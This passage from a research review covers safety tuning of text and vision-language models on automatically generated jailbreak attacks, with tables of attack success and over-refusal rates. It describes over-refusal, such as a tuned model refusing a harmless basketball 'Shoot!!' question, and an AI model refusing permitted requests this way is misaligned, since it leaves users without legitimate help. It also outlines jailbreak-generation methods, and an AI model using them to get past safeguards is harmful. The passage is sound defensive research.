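Samvelyan and colleagues want diverse training data for a similar reason. Wallace and colleagues add that models quickly overfit to the patterns in a fixed set of attacks and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

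### Experiments on text-only models

Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to fill 15 archives with 100 attacks each on Llama 2 7B Chat. They tuned the model on 12 archives and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 test prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent as judged by GPT-4, and from 95 to 0.7 per cent as judged by Llama Guard. Although the test prompts were new, every archive covers the same 100 combinations of risk and style, so the training set held about a dozen examples of each combination.

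After tuning, PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14 per cent to zero, even though PAIR was not used to produce the training data. But PAIR was already weak against this model, so the result is only modest evidence of wider protection.

Samvelyan and colleagues then reran Rainbow Teaming on the tuned model. The model refused almost every attack the generator had found earlier, but after 2,000 iterations, 39 per cent of the new attacks in the archive succeeded, compared with 92 per cent before tuning. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of attack and tuning to help, but did not run any.

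To compare generators as sources of training data, Lee and colleagues tuned six copies of Gemma 2B, each on 1,024 prompts from a different method, and tested every copy on every method's prompts. The copy tuned on prompts from their two-stage GFlowNet attacker was the most resistant to the other reinforcement-learning attackers. None of the other copies withstood the two-stage attacker.

The test of the two-stage copy was weak, because the novelty-rewarded attacker never succeeded against the original Gemma 2B and plain reinforcement learning produced almost the same prompt every time. The failure of the other copies is better evidence that variety matters. The plain attacker's training set contained effective attacks but lacked variety, since its prompts had succeeded more often before tuning than the two-stage attacker's. The remaining sets are less informative, because at most 18 per cent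 of their prompts worked. Lee and colleagues also tested the copies with prompts generated before the tuning, so no attacker could adapt.

### Tuning a vision-language model on ARMs' attacks

Chen and colleagues tuned InternVL3-38B on 2,000 examples from ARMs-Bench, their dataset of successful attacks, mixed with 4,000 ordinary multimodal tasks. ARMs had collected these attacks against Claude models and GPT-4o, not InternVL3. For comparison, they tuned one copy on ordinary data alone and another on ordinary data plus 2,000 JailbreakV examples paired with standard refusals.

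The first six rows of this table show attack success, where lower is safer. The last three show accuracy on tests of general ability.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary data only | With JailbreakV | With ARMs-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-Attack, StrongReject | 67.7% | 66.5% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| X-Teaming, StrongReject | 82.7% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 17.3% |
| ARMs, StrongReject | 98.5% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 69.6% |
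| SI-Attack, EU AI Act | 67.7% | 70.8% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| X-Teaming, EU AI Act | 50.8% | 53.8% | 56.9% | 3.1% |
| ARMs, EU AI Act | 87.7% | 89.2% | 87.7% | 29.2% |
| MMMU | 63.8% | 64.9% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | 44.0% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 40.5% |
| MathVista | 71.0% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 71.7% |

SI-Attack scrambles text and pictures by a fixed procedure, and it failed completely against the model tuned on ARMs-Bench. Some of ARMs' own tools also scramble their input, so the training data probably included similar attacks. X-Teaming is a harder test because it rewrites its text when the judge's score falls. Its success rate dropped to 17.3 per cent, and to two of the 65 EU cases, which is the best evidence here that the protection carries over to another generator. With a larger budget, X-Teaming might have succeeded more often.

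ARMs can change tools as well as wording, and it still scored 69.6 per cent on StrongReject. Part of the difference from SI-Attack may be due to ARMs' budget of 30 turns per goal.

The ARMs rate fell much further on the EU set, to 29.2 per cent. ARMs-Bench covers the same 13 EU categories as the test, which may have helped the model. The EU rate also counts only top scores, so slightly less harmful responses can lower it much more than they lower the StrongReject average.

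Tuning on JailbreakV gave no protection against ARMs or X-Teaming. This fits the argument for variety but does not isolate the effect of variety, because the ARMs-Bench examples also had reasoned refusals and extra input changes to make the training more robust. A cleaner comparison would pair the same style of refusal with 2,000 attacks from a single tool.

Tuning mostly preserved general ability. MMMU and MathVista scores rose slightly, while MMMU-Pro fell by 3.5 points. Tuning on ordinary data alone lowered the MMMU-Pro score by 1.1 points, so the attacks and refusals probably account for only part of the loss.

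### Recorded attacks and generators that adapt

A recorded attack tests whether the model now refuses a particular input, while a generator that adapts can search for other inputs that still work. Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses and the recorded attacks exploit 15 of them. Tuning could fix all 15 and reduce the success rate of the recorded attacks to zero, but a generator would need to find only one of the other five to succeed.

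Recorded attacks and adaptive attackers are both useful for testing. A developer can replay recorded attacks with little effort after every update to check that old weaknesses have not returned. But the results do not show how the model would fare against someone who keeps trying, and Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers evaluate many multimodal defences without an adaptive attacker.

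### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing too much, which researchers call over-refusal. To check for damage from tuning, Chen and colleagues used the three ability tests in the table, Lee and colleagues used six standard language tasks, and Samvelyan and colleagues used mathematics, general knowledge and a helpfulness score. None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that look harmful, so good scores on them do not rule out over-refusal.

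Yousaf and colleagues measured it directly by tuning LLaVA-CoT, a VLM that reasons in writing before it answers, on three existing safety datasets and one of their own. In this table, attack success is the average for FigStep and a subset of JailbreakV, the refusal rate is the average for two sets of harmless requests (MMSafetyAware and MOSSBench), and ability is the average for five ordinary tests.

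| Safety data | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% | 61.5% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 61.1% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 60.3% |
| Self-written responses | 1.7% | 55.9% | 62.2% |

With Think-in-Safety, the refusal rate more than doubled while general ability fell by less than half a point. In one test, the model received a photograph of a basketball game and had to judge whether "Shoot!!" was safe in that setting. It reasoned that the sentence probably referred to basketball, then refused to answer because the word could also refer to violence.

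ARMs did not generate these datasets, and the mix of training examples matters, so the figures do not carry over directly to Chen and colleagues' model. But Think-in-Safety also uses reasoned refusals written by a stronger model, and Yousaf and colleagues suspect that this is part of the problem. The stronger model has its own style and its own threshold for refusing, and copying them moves the tuned model away from its earlier behaviour.

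Their alternative has the original model write its own training responses. For a harmful request, the model drafts its reasoning, revises the draft with guidance about the harm, and then writes an answer with separate guidance. In a test of the stages, guiding only the reasoning left attack success at 29.9 per cent, and guiding the answer as well cut it to 1.7 per cent. For harmless requests, the model responds without guidance.

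With the same training inputs, self-written responses removed about two fifths of the extra refusals that Think-in-Safety caused. On another VLM, R1-OneVision, the refusal rate on harmless MOSSBench requests rose from 3.3 to 48.3 per cent even with self-written responses. Copying another model's refusal threshold therefore explains only part of the over-refusal.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that safety tuning raised refusal of harmless MOSSBench requests. But the tuned models refused more of the matching harmful requests too, so the extra refusals do not necessarily mean worse judgement. When given safety instructions instead of tuning, one model, Qwen3-VL, refused 40.3 per cent of the harmless requests, more than its tuned versions did.

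The measurements are fairly limited. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) points out that MOSSBench has only 300 requests, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way for a rate near 50 per cent. *DUAL-Bench* also scores a third kind of response, called safe completion, in which the model helps with the acceptable part of a request and leaves out the harmful part. Training on safe completions instead of flat refusals might reduce over-refusal, but the tuning experiments with generated attacks have not tested this.

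### Training attacker and defender together

A fixed training set cannot include attacks that start to work only after tuning. Joint training addresses this by updating the attacker as the target (usually called the defender) improves. In text-only work, joint training has also kept attacks more varied than training an attacker alone did.

In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use GRPO to train two multimodal models in turns, an attacker and a defender. In each round, the attacker receives a picture and either writes a harmful question about it or makes an old attack harder to recognise. The attacker earns a reward of 1 if its output has the required format and a separate safety model judges the defender's response unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The trained attacker then writes a large batch of questions. Dai and colleagues keep those that succeed in at least half of repeated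 trials, add an equal number of ordinary examples, and train the defender on the mixture.

The defender scores 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering an ordinary one, and 0 otherwise. If it refused everything, it would average 0.5 on the mixture, but it would average 1 if there were no ordinary requests. The attacker also writes harmful questions about harmless pictures, so the defender can't succeed just by refusing certain pictures. However, a program detects refusals by looking for common phrases, so a safe answer to a harmful request scores 0 unless it contains one of them.

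Dai and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced attack success on JailbreakV, FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SafeBench while preserving scores on MMMU and MMMU-Pro. They also monitor the defender for over-refusal and the attacker for repetition, so they can stop training before either problem becomes severe. The four safety benchmarks are collections of existing attacks, so good results on them do not show that the defender would resist a new generator. The attacker also changes only the text, not the images.

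*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains an attacker that edits pictures. Its defender learns to answer questions correctly despite the edits, rather than to refuse harmful requests. The defender trains only on edited pictures for which it gives the right answer between three and seven times in repeated trials, which excludes examples too easy or too hard to teach it much. A similar attacker might work for safety training, but it would need a different reward.

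Researchers have tried other ways to keep the defender useful in text-only systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the attacker and defender several graded rewards to balance safety against usefulness, and trained the attacker in stages beforehand so that the defender would not dominate. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. Each defender earns its reward by resisting an injected instruction and finishing the user's original task, so it gains nothing by refusing the task. That reward suits prompt injection, where the user has a legitimate task, but a jailbreak often contains none, so a defender trained against jailbreaks needs separate harmless requests.

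OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 as the company's most robust model against prompt injection at the time, but they call robustness "far from solved".

### A more convincing test

A stronger test of tuning would use generators that did not produce any of the training data. They should come from several families, such as a trained attacker, a search over strategies and an agent with tools, and they should not all rely on the same language model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ARMs and X-Teaming both used GPT-4o to write attacks. Each generator should attack the model before and after tuning with the same budget, and be free to learn from the tuned model's responses. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts on both versions.

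Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one that has similar words and a similar picture. The model would get credit for a pair only if it refused the harmful request and helped with the harmless one. A model that refused everything or answered everything would score zero.

Yousaf and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how much this could change the results. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, the original LLaVA-CoT would handle 29 per cent of pairs correctly (0.419 × 0.693), the version tuned on Think-in-Safety 28 per cent, and the version tuned on self-written responses 43 per cent. The averages come from separate benchmarks, so real pairs could give different results. Tuning on Think-in-Safety cut attack success from 58.1 to 2.8 per cent, but on this estimate it made the model no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.
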